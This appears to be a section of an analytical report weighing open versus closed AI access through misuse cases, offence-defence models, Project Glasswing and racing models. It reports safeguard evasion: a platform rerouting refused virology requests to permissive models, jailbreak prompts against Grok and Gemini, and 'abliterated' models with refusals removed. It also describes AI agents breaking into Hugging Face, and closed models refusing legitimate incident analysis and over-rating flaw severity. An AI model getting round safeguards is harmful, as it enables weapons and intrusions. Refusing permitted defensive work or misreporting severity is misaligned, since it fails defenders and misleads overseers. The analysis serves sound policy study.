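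In September 2026 Anthropic also described five cases in which people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. All five involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. In one, a platform that served dozens of life scientists evaded Anthropic's regional blocks. When Claude refused to help with a project to make a virus more transmissible, the platform sent such requests to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about work on bird flu, but safeguards restricted this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help to be mostly clerical. In a third, the much stronger Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a whole grant application for research on the virus family that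 includes smallpox. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, and Claude's safeguards allowed the request. The last two cases involved work on venoms and toxins that could lead to either a painkiller or a poison.

These cases suggest that AI saves time for people who could already do dangerous work, which would raise $p$ for a given $N$ if any of them meant harm. They don't show novices becoming capable, since everyone involved already had the skill, and Anthropic does not read them as a sign of an imminent attack. The platform case also suggests that with refusals, as with published weights, the most permissive developer sets the level of protection.

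### How far AI helps hackers

The evidence on hacking comes mostly from misuse that companies have caught, so it has no control group, but it points more clearly towards AI helping less skilled attackers. Anthropic reports that a politically motivated hacker using stolen access keys, several profit-seeking criminals and a state spy each kept up campaigns against many victims. The company believes each campaign would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. One suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters stole login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another intruder started with a single stolen token and gained full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

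Anthropic chose these as its most notable cases and says that they aren't typical. AI Brief's *Anthropic maps AI-enabled cyber abuse across 832 banned accounts* (2026) gives a broader count. Of those accounts, banned between March 2025 and March 2026, 67.3% had used AI to help write malicious software, but only 6.5% had used it to move around inside a network they had already entered. Most were still using AI to prepare attacks. Even so, hacking seems to be the first kind of misuse that AI has made more people capable of. An AI agent can carry out the work on a computer, whereas a biologist still has to handle the cells.

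Open models have been catching up in the same field. In August Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its new GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had trained the model for this skill by letting it practise. OpenAI's Greg Brockman responded that open models with such abilities would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which quotes Brockman, suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated, citing Kimi K3's failure on the Chrome flaws. That failure is somewhat reassuring about Kimi K3, but much less so about a later model trained specifically to find such flaws.

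### Refusals that the user can remove

Many more people could misuse a model than do, partly because the model refuses some of their requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the tasks that SaferAI, a non-profit, gave it in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking tests on it.

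CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 helps to develop working cyberattacks but blocks some sensitive biological questions, though fewer than American models do. CAISI also found it potentially harder to trick than other Chinese open models. However, people who run the model on their own machines can remove its safeguards, and many people evidently want models without them. CBS News searched Hugging Face for "abliterated", a term for models whose refusals have been removed, and found more than 8,000 models.

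The safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of prompts, across many topics, that defeat those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the developers of closed models can fix these weaknesses and ban the people who exploit them.

In Sotos's model, if a company hosts an AI model and stops a share $b$ of harmful attempts, the yearly risk falls from $Np$ to $Np(1-b)$. Stopping 90% of attempts reduces risk as much as cutting the number of capable users tenfold, and hardly affects anyone else's access. For downloaded weights, the developer's $b$ is close to zero. A host also can't count on its 90% if the people it turns away can download an equally able model, so its safeguards reduce risk much more when its model is even a few months ahead of open ones.

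### Would small attacks come first?

Sotos's model ends with the first success and leaves out what people might learn before it. Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that they would learn in time. Terrorists have mostly been bad at biology. The median number of deaths in the attacks by non-state groups on Wikipedia's list is zero, and most of the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, don't scale to mass killing. Alexander argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An attacker who would have killed one person will then kill two, and a frightened government will restrict open models long before anybody can wipe out a town. Hacking would follow the same pattern, causing billions of dollars in damage before a ban.

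The strongest objection to this, which Alexander raises, is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the doubling and the thousandfold increase in effectiveness. Suppose, for illustration, that somebody makes a serious attempt once every two years on average. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If effectiveness doubles every year, the interval lasts nine years and the chance that it contains no attempt is about 1%. If it doubles every two months, the interval lasts a year and a half and the chance is 47%.

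Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone should get people's attention. The first point helps a good deal, since four times as many attempts would reduce the 47% to 5%. The second depends on whether a wave of hacking would lead governments to restrict models that are dangerous in biology, and they may well treat the hacking as a problem for software companies. Small attacks can also inspire more attacks. Bostrom expects that once one easy nuke had gone off, many more people would get the idea.

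The argument is weakest where model weights are already public, because a ban after the first deaths could stop new releases but could not recall the models people had already downloaded. The ban would come in time only if those models were too weak to help someone cause much greater harm.

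## Whether wide access helps defenders as much as attackers

The July letter in favour of open weights, as quoted by CBS News, argues that people who face attackers with advanced AI need models of comparable ability to detect threats, simulate them and respond. If this is right, giving everybody a stronger model might leave the world no more dangerous than before. That depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. This balance may be very different in software and in biology.

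### What decides the balance

The usual measure of the balance between attack and defence is relative cost. If a state has to spend $3 million on its army to defeat a neighbour that spends $1 million on defence, the ratio is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that this ratio can change when both sides spend more. For example, half a wall along a border does little good, because an attacker can go round it, so a complete wall is worth much more than twice as much. France's Maginot Line left the Belgian border uncovered, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany's invasion plan in the Second World War exploited the gap.

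Software flaws work in a similar way. A zero day is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a system has $V$ flaws, the attacker has the capacity to find $A$ of them and the defender $D$, and each side finds its flaws at random. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the expected number of zero days is

$$E[Z]=\min(V,A)\times\frac{V-\min(V,D)}{V}$$

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds ten, the attacker has on average nine that the defender missed. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25. But if each finds 90, the attacker has nine again, and if both find everything, the attacker has none. Better tools for both sides therefore help attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that defenders do better still if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws.

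The model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but somebody still has to repair it. If defenders repair a share $r$ of the flaws they find, and both sides find $x$, the attacker is left with

$$x\left(1-\frac{rx}{V}\right)$$

usable flaws. The table shows how much this matters.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable by the attacker if defenders repair all they find | Usable if they repair a quarter |
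|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 44 |
| 90 | 9 | 70 |
| 100 | 0 | 75 |

When $r$ is below one half, the expression rises all the way to $x=V$, so giving both sides better tools keeps helping attackers until everyone can find every flaw.

It also matters who gets the tools first. If defenders can find 90 of the 100 flaws while attackers can find only ten, and the defenders repair all 90, the attackers are left with one. If those numbers are reversed, the attackers are left with 81.

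*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) applies similar reasoning to publishing research. It responds to a debate over GPT-2, a language model whose full weights OpenAI held back in 2019 for fear of misuse. Critics of that decision borrowed their argument from computer security, where researchers publish flaws after giving the software's maker time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that this works for software because a patch often takes only weeks to make, removes the flaw completely, and can reach everyone through automatic updates. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway.

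Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which is expensive and inconvenient, so the publication helped burglars more directly than landlords. Shevlane and Dafoe also note that publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it. By that reasoning, releasing a model's weights should help a criminal gang more than a major intelligence service. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that openness probably brings weaker security benefits in AI than in computer security. That seems right for AI in general, but a model that finds software flaws is a computer security tool, so the older argument for openness applies more strongly to it.

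### Why defence may win in software

In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak argues that AI will in the end help defenders of software more than attackers. Software is insecure today partly because companies earn money from new features, while the cost of a security flaw often falls on someone else. Barak contrasts this with TeX, a typesetting program whose creator, the computer scientist Donald Knuth, stopped adding features in 1990 and has only fixed bugs since. TeX is now nearly free of bugs. If AI makes coding almost free, companies will no longer have to choose between features and fixes. AI may also eventually make it practical to prove mathematically that a large program does what its designers intended.

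Many break-ins also succeed because nobody has installed an update or configured a system properly. Hospitals and city halls can't afford a security team that works around the clock, but they might be able to afford AI agents that do. Barak admits that attackers may adopt AI earlier than defenders, and that people can trick AI systems much as they trick employees, but he expects AI systems to become harder to trick.

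This argument is convincing for organisations that want to be secure. It is less convincing for a company that doesn't bear the losses its flaws cause, because someone still has to prioritise even an easy fix. People will also write more code when coding takes less effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that no new flaws appear while attackers and defenders are searching, and they expect defence to gain a decisive advantage only if defenders can find flaws faster than programmers introduce them.

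So far, AI has greatly sped up the discovery of software vulnerabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an advanced model to selected defenders, and several of them soon reported finding bugs more than ten times as fast, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The security company VulnCheck's review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts 93,450 vulnerabilities published across all software from January 1 to November 9, 2026.

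Defenders know about published flaws and can repair them, so a high count partly reflects their success. But if attackers exploit a steady share of published flaws, the number they exploit grows as fast as the number published. We can't tell from the count alone whether software is still on the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where both sides find more flaws and attackers gain, or how far away the turning point is.

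### Adaptation buffers

If the early period favours attackers, defenders need a head start. Toner proposes to get it from the adaptation buffer, the time between when we learn what a new AI capability will let attackers do and when attackers can get that capability.

The first step is to detect the capability early. Developers can test their newest models for dangerous skills, and with a good forecast, the buffer can start before any model has those skills. The second step is to delay the capability's spread, for example by keeping frontier models private while comparable open models are still months away. Toner supports such delays but opposes trying to prevent the spread forever.

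The third step is to use the time to prepare. Governments could warn power grid operators and help them rework their security, software companies could build the best AI models into widely used defensive products, and both could plan how to recover from a large attack. Toner thinks that using the frontier model to defend against weaker ones works to some extent in some cases, though some people argue that it always works. Toner treats this defense as only one purpose of a buffer.

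Defenders have little time to prepare for hacking with open models, which have recently trailed closed ones in cyber skills by about four to seven months. By convention, people who find a flaw keep it secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out, so that users can update. A software maker that takes the full 90 days to produce a patch uses up three months of that time before its customers can install it.

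### What Project Glasswing found and what got repaired

Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far to use an adaptation buffer. Anthropic started it on April 7, 2026, after its model Claude Mythos Preview proved able to find unknown flaws and write working attacks without help. Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders instead of releasing it to the public. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia among the partners. Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organisations at the start, and the Cloud Security Alliance reports that about 150 more in over 15 countries joined later.

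Anthropic reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own products in the first weeks. Cloudflare, which handles a lot of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. These companies have engineers who know the code and can change it the same day.

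Anthropic also scanned open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. By May 22 the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects. One, in an encryption library that billions of devices use, would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine to a visitor's browser. Maintainers have since repaired it. Outside firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated serious and confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were serious.

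Most of the flaws found in open-source software remain unpatched. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) counts 37,966 possible flaws as of November 2. Anthropic had reported 5,087 of them to maintainers, who had patched 629. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives a much lower number of fixes, citing Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, which marks 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers.

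According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, the figure of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered Anthropic's report, while the figure of 217 counts those marked "fixed" in the ledger. Neither figure includes repairs that partners such as Microsoft made to their own software.

The verdict on the project depends partly on which count of fixes is used. VulnCheck says that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between September and November but only 15 fixes, a figure it takes from the ledger, and calls the overall result a staggering failure. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) noted that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws. By the dashboard's count, maintainers had fixed another 208 by November, so repairs hadn't stalled.

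But maintainers are still too slow. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Since then, Anthropic has reported 3,491 more and maintainers have patched 532 more, so more than six new reports have arrived for each repair. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic sent nothing more. Some reports are mistaken or concern flaws that don't need fixing, so the real backlog is smaller. But a released patch protects only the users who install it, and attackers can use it to find the flaw in systems that haven't been updated.

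Mistaken reports also take up time that maintainers could have spent on repairs. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 published so far, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine still await assessment. Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the findings as high or critical in severity, while the maintainers rated 51.3% of them that high. Anthropic has sent thousands of unchecked reports to projects that asked for them.

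How quickly flaws get fixed depends partly on who checks them. KIberblick runs a small AI search for flaws and checks each one before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Companies that repair their own code are also much faster than volunteers. Anthropic says customers of its Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

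Maintainers have patched about 12% of the reported flaws. In the repair model above, better tools for both sides keep helping attackers unless defenders repair more than half of the flaws they find. The comparison is rough because many reports are recent and some are false, but it suggests that more powerful search tools would now do little for maintainers and help attackers a lot.

VulnCheck reads two other figures as signs of failure. First, attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits Anthropic with finding, so it doubts that the flaws were ever very useful to attackers. But we would also expect a low number if defenders had fixed the flaws before attackers found them. Second, the number of findings marked as duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to 1,654 by November. VulnCheck had warned that other people would find and fix the flaws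 while Anthropic's reports waited. If that explains the duplicates, independent searchers are finding many of the same flaws. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, such overlap helps defenders, but only once they have repaired the flaws. Until then, it means an attacker with a similar AI model can probably find them too.

### When a closed model turns a defender away

Glasswing chooses defenders in advance, which leaves out everyone it didn't choose. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that they first tried leading closed models, but the work required sending the models real attack commands, and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identifies the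 models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of days and did not send the stolen passwords and keys in the log outside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model of their own tested and ready before an attack, but says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

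This is good evidence that open weights can help defenders, and that a model several months behind the frontier is sometimes good enough. It is weaker evidence that defenders need open weights. Anthropic already had a programme that lifts some safeguards for vetted security professionals, and a wider version might have allowed this work. Still, vetting only helps people who apply before they need access, and it doesn't keep sensitive data in-house.

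Defenders can also lose access to a hosted model. When a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models in June, about 100 security leaders protested that this took the best models away from defenders, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. The article points out that the open-weights camp makes the same argument against banning Chinese models, though Anthropic wanted to keep selling a model it controls rather than publish one.

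Anthropic has since tried to reach more defenders without giving them the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the model in the background and return only a result, such as a suggested patch. A customer can have its own code scanned but can't ask the model to write an attack. This would suit a hospital that wants its software repaired, but not investigators like Hugging Face's, who had to ask a model unusual questions directly.

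### Why biology may favour attackers

In a reply published by Anthropic, Amodei disputes the July letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. Amodei's example of defence is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. Amodei presents this imbalance as an unproven possibility to test before models are released.

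The conditions that make software patches effective all hold less well for vaccines. Scientists may not be able to make a good vaccine, and Shevlane and Dafoe give HIV as an example. If scientists do make one, somebody has to test it, manufacture billions of doses and persuade people to take them. An attacker could also choose among many viruses or alter one, so a stock of vaccines against known threats would still leave people vulnerable to others.

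Barak is less sure which side AI will favour in biology than in software. An attacker has to obtain materials, make the weapon and spread it without being caught, and such attacks have been very rare. But Barak also thinks lack of knowledge is a greater obstacle for biological weapons than for other mass-casualty weapons, so AI could make the most difference there.

Protective measures and early detection could narrow the gap, as a hypothetical outbreak shows. Suppose a virus has infected 100 people, the number doubles every week, and a vaccine takes a year. The virus will have infected about 100 million people in 20 weeks, long before the vaccine is ready. If masks and other protective measures stretch the doubling time to three weeks, reaching that number takes 60 weeks, and the vaccine arrives in time for most people. Detecting the outbreak at 100 infections instead of 12,800 gains seven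 weeks at the original doubling rate.

Barak and Toner both recommend better disease monitoring, faster vaccine production and more protective equipment. Toner adds broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and a universal flu vaccine. Many of these measures work against more than one germ, so defenders don't need to guess which one an attacker will choose. Both also want companies that make custom DNA to screen their orders. Screening could stop an attack before it starts, and there are far fewer companies to cover than people to vaccinate, but an attacker may need only one company that doesn't screen.

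Few of these defences require most people to have a powerful model. Health agencies, vaccine makers and a few thousand laboratories would do nearly all the work, and they could use AI under a vetting scheme. Giving a billion people the same biological skills would add many possible attackers and few defenders. Software is different, because millions of organisations have systems to protect. The security argument for broad access is therefore much stronger for code repair than for virology, and a developer that hosts its model can offer code repair widely while restricting virology.

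### When the buffer is too short

A buffer is too short when defences take longer to build than the dangerous capability takes to spread. This is most likely in biology, where defences take years. The buffer there may also be very short, since an open model nearly matched the frontier on a practical biology test in 2025. Governments would therefore have to start building defences based on a forecast, before anyone had demonstrated the danger. Toner thinks the buffer has already begun for AI that helps novices make known germs.

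Toner describes other ways to fail. A new technique may suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, giving attackers and defenders the new skill at the same time. Operators of power grids and water systems may be unable to overhaul their security in time. Or AI may advance so fast that several new threats arrive at once, during economic and political turmoil. Toner is not optimistic about our chances in that last case.

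The method also depends on the first developer giving a warning. If a hostile state trained the most capable model in secret, its victims might not learn of the new capability until the first attack. Toner does not extend the argument to AI systems that escape control, because we have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than ourselves.

### Whether more compute is enough

Barak has a more general reason to think that good actors can protect everyone. If intelligence grows with compute, and good actors have much more compute than bad ones and use it wisely, they can predict what attackers will do and find defences that attackers haven't thought of. This could give defenders the advantage in many contests.

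Wide access probably helps defenders as much as attackers where defenders already monitor what they have to protect. Hugging Face first noticed its intruders because it was using AI to sort through security alerts, and its staff then used AI to analyse the attack as fast as it had unfolded. More compute lets defenders examine more events, more often, and lets a company that hosts a model check more of its users' requests.

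In the model of 100 software flaws, though, a compute advantage soon stops helping. Suppose defenders have a thousand times as much compute and find every flaw, while attackers find ten. The attackers still have about nine flaws to use if the defenders repair 12% of them all, but an average of only 0.1 if the defenders repair 99%. Once defenders have found every flaw, more compute helps only if it speeds up repairs, perhaps by writing and testing patches. In a pandemic, the limits are clinical trials, factories and people's behaviour, and more chips would ease these only a little.

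Attackers may not need much compute either, since an open model can attempt a complete simulated network attack for less than $50. If AI protected 99% of a million small organisations, 10,000 would remain exposed, and an attacker could choose among them. A more intelligent defender has only a limited advantage over an attacker who chooses at random because, as Barak notes, the defender can predict the attacker's strategy but not the random choices within it.

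The claim also assumes that the side with more compute is good. A government that used its data centres to attack could have more compute than all its victims combined. Even among well-meaning owners, large companies hold most of the compute, while many of the weakest systems belong to hospitals, local governments and volunteers, so the companies would have to use some of their compute to protect other people's systems. Anthropic's new fund offers $35 million in AI credits to organisations that secure open-source software. This should help to produce patches, but a city hall that uses the software will still need someone to install them.

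## How the number of developers affects racing and safety

Developers who race one another leave defenders less time to prepare for each new AI capability. A developer that fears losing may also skip the work needed to keep its own system under control. The risk of racing depends on the number of developers rather than the number of users, since a company without rivals could serve a billion people without racing anyone. Broad access to AGI therefore need not make racing worse, unless it comes from having many developers.

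### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model, which later work still builds on, of $n$ teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c-s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

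The number $\mu$ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping safety precautions. If $\mu$ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much ground as it would by going from the lowest possible skill to the highest. If $\mu$ is 5, it gains only a fifth as much as it would from that increase in skill.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$. The enmity $e$ is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins, and 1 if it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

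Start with teams that don't know how capable anyone is, themselves included. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this position in 2013, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All teams then choose the same $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning in place of an equally careful rival is worth $s-s(1-e)$, or $se$, so the team gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But it would have won $1/n$ of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by $\varepsilon$, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

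$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

The probability of a disaster is therefore

$$P(\text{disaster})=1-\frac{\mu}{en}$$

as long as $\mu$ is smaller than $en$. If it is larger, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero.

When $e$ and $\mu$ are both 1, the risk is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five. Extra rivals reduce a team's expected loss from cutting a corner, because the cut only hurts a team that would have won anyway, and that is less likely with more rivals. The gain from cutting a corner stays the same, because $\varepsilon/\mu$ doesn't depend on $n$. Enmity matters as much as the number of teams because the formula contains only their product, so four teams with an enmity of 0.5 are as dangerous as two with an enmity of 1.

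### When more teams are safer

The result can reverse if each team knows its own capability but not the others'. A team with capability $x$ then chooses

$$s(x)=\frac{x}{e(n-1)+1}$$

up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams cut corners, and teams whose capability exceeds $e(n-1)+1$ take full precautions. At an enmity of 0.5, this threshold is 1.5 for two teams and 3 for five.

| Importance of skill | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
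|---|---|---|
| $\mu=1$ | 56% | 72% |
| $\mu=5$ | 3.0% | 1.3% |

When $\mu$ is 1, every team is below the threshold, so they all cut corners, and they cut more when they have more rivals. When $\mu$ is 5, the most capable team always wins, so a disaster can happen only if *all* the teams are below the threshold. The threshold is 1.5 with two teams and 3 with five, so the chance that every team falls below it is $(1.5/5)^2$, or 9%, for two teams and $(3/5)^5$, or 7.8%, for five. The best of five weak teams also tends to be closer to its threshold than the better of two, so its average risk is one in six instead of one in three. Multiplying this risk by the chance that all the teams are weak gives a total risk of 1.3% for five teams and 3.0% for two. At this enmity, five teams become safer than two once $\mu$ passes about 3.8.

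This exception probably doesn't describe today's frontier. It applies only if skill matters far more than corner-cutting and teams don't know their rivals' capabilities, but the leading developers sell their models and publish test scores. Armstrong and colleagues find that when all teams know one another's capabilities, extra teams always add risk. The leader's safety level is then its lead over the second team divided by the enmity $e$, so a lead of 0.3 with an enmity of 0.5 gives a safety level of 0.6. Adding teams shrinks the lead on average. Distillation and theft also shrink it, so they can make the leader less careful even if the copier never wins.

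Knowledge of the teams' capabilities increases the risk in this model. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and $\mu$ at 2, the risk is zero when neither team knows any capability, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when both know both. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take fewer safety precautions.

### A prize and a shared danger

In the model from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), labs choose how fast to advance rather than what precautions to take. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends 5% of its compute on safety and divides the rest between research and customers. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower lab reaches each dangerous stage better prepared.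 A catastrophe at one lab ruins all of them. If no catastrophe occurs, the labs compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

The main inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group. Three labs working at full speed get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan treats 75% as the top of a range and doesn't offer these figures as estimates of the real danger.

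A lab will accept another month of delay if the month removes enough danger. Gan calls the amount it demands the hurdle, and measures it as a fall in the total hazard of the takeoff period. For $N$ labs it is

$$\text{hurdle}=Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Here $r$ is the monthly discount rate of 0.25%, $\kappa$ measures how much the prize depends on arriving early, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. The first term multiplies the discount rate by $N$ because each lab counts only one $N$th of the danger its own speed adds. The second term comes from the chance to take the prize from $N-1$ rivals. For three labs, the first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%.

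| | Hurdle for a month's delay | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.25% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Two labs racing | 5.0% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 10.6% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule sets the same research share for all the labs at the level that is best for them jointly, which is 0.06% of their compute, close to a halt. The rule would also delay any benefits from the finished AI by more than four years, and the model doesn't include that loss. A milder rule that delays completion by at most a year leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

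Gan's model can't show whether labs race, because Gan assumed that they put half their compute into research and then chose $\kappa$ to produce that result. It can show how strong the pull of the prize would have to be for them to do so. The results also depend heavily on the danger the labs face. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the three labs' hurdle is only 1.7%, and a common rule cuts the risk to 3.8%. The comparison between different numbers of labs also assumes that four labs at a given pace create no more danger in total than two. If each lab adds its own danger, having more labs can make each of them slow down, but in Gan's examples the total risk still rises with each added lab, from one to five.

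A lab that slows down alone reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a rule for all three labs would. If it cuts its research to the level the rule would set, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50% of compute to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is about 27% of what the rule would achieve. A voluntary pledge by all three wouldn't last, because each lab would gain by breaking it.

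Gan assumes that every new lab has its own compute, whereas *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that firms divide a fixed pool of resources. It also finds that more firms mean more danger, because the industry moves resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they all race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. According to Dziuda, in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school, a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster and ask for regulation but keep building. A rule that also bound their rivals would let them slow down without losing the race.

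In the same model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They raise the risk when there are many firms but may lower it when there are few, because the firms can then do more safety work as well as move faster. Limiting chips could therefore increase the risk if only a few developers are left.

### If every lab published everything at once

Gan finds that complete openness would end the race between labs, although secrecy seems like the natural way to keep a dangerous technology from spreading. If every lab publishes every finding immediately, they all work from the same frontier, so no lab can get ahead and the prize gives none of them a reason to hurry.

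Openness also makes each lab take account of all the danger it adds. With three labs, extra research by one moves all three forward, so it brings that lab's own finishing date forward by only a third as much as private research would, while adding just as much danger. Each month a lab gains therefore adds three times as much danger, and the labs settle at the same slow pace as under the common rule.

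Gan lists several ways in which real releases fall short of this. A lab that delays publication keeps its head start during the delay. A lab that keeps some research private again has a reason to hurry, and the temptation to withhold research may be greatest when everyone else is publishing. Foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out, can also read what domestic labs publish. Moonshot, for example, published Kimi K3's weights and technical report only after training finished, and its American rivals had no duty to publish anything in return.

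The model also omits misuse. If developers published every frontier advance the day they made it, attackers would get it at the same time as defenders, and there would be no adaptation buffer. Full publication would thus remove one danger but make misuse much worse. A narrower kind of sharing, such as the research transparency in the AI Futures Project's plan *AI 2040*, might keep some of the benefit. But partial openness could also leave the labs evenly matched and still competing for a prize, which is when the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model takes the fewest precautions.

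### When two firms hold back

In September 2026 Amodei called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, two firms can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. Safety advances at a fixed speed $g$, below the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. At top speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate $\alpha$, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate $\beta$.

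In the simplest version, the risk is a constant $\lambda$ per year whenever capability is ahead of safety. Two comparisons then settle the matter:

- If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each firm's profits grow faster by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. When $\lambda$ is below this amount, racing is worth the risk even if both do it, and restraint can't last.
- If one firm slows to the pace of safety while its rival keeps racing, its growth falls by $(1-g)\alpha$. When $\lambda$ is above this amount, slowing down pays even against a rival that never stops, and it's mutual racing that can't last.

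If the risk is between the two limits, either racing or restraint can persist. In an invented example, a firm's own progress raises its profits by 60% a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 40%, and developing safely means moving at half the top speed. The limits are then 10% and 30% a year. Two firms that put the risk of disaster at 5% a year will race. At 20%, both would prefer restraint, but each will race if it expects the other to.

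In the middle range, a firm that trusts its rival to hold back has good reason to hold back too, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also disputes the argument that if we don't build AGI, "they" will. But Fudenberg and Koh's lower range gives that argument some support, because firms that think the risk is small will race however much they trust their rivals. The model counts only the profits firms would lose in a disaster, so firms that also cared about the people harmed would be easier to restrain.

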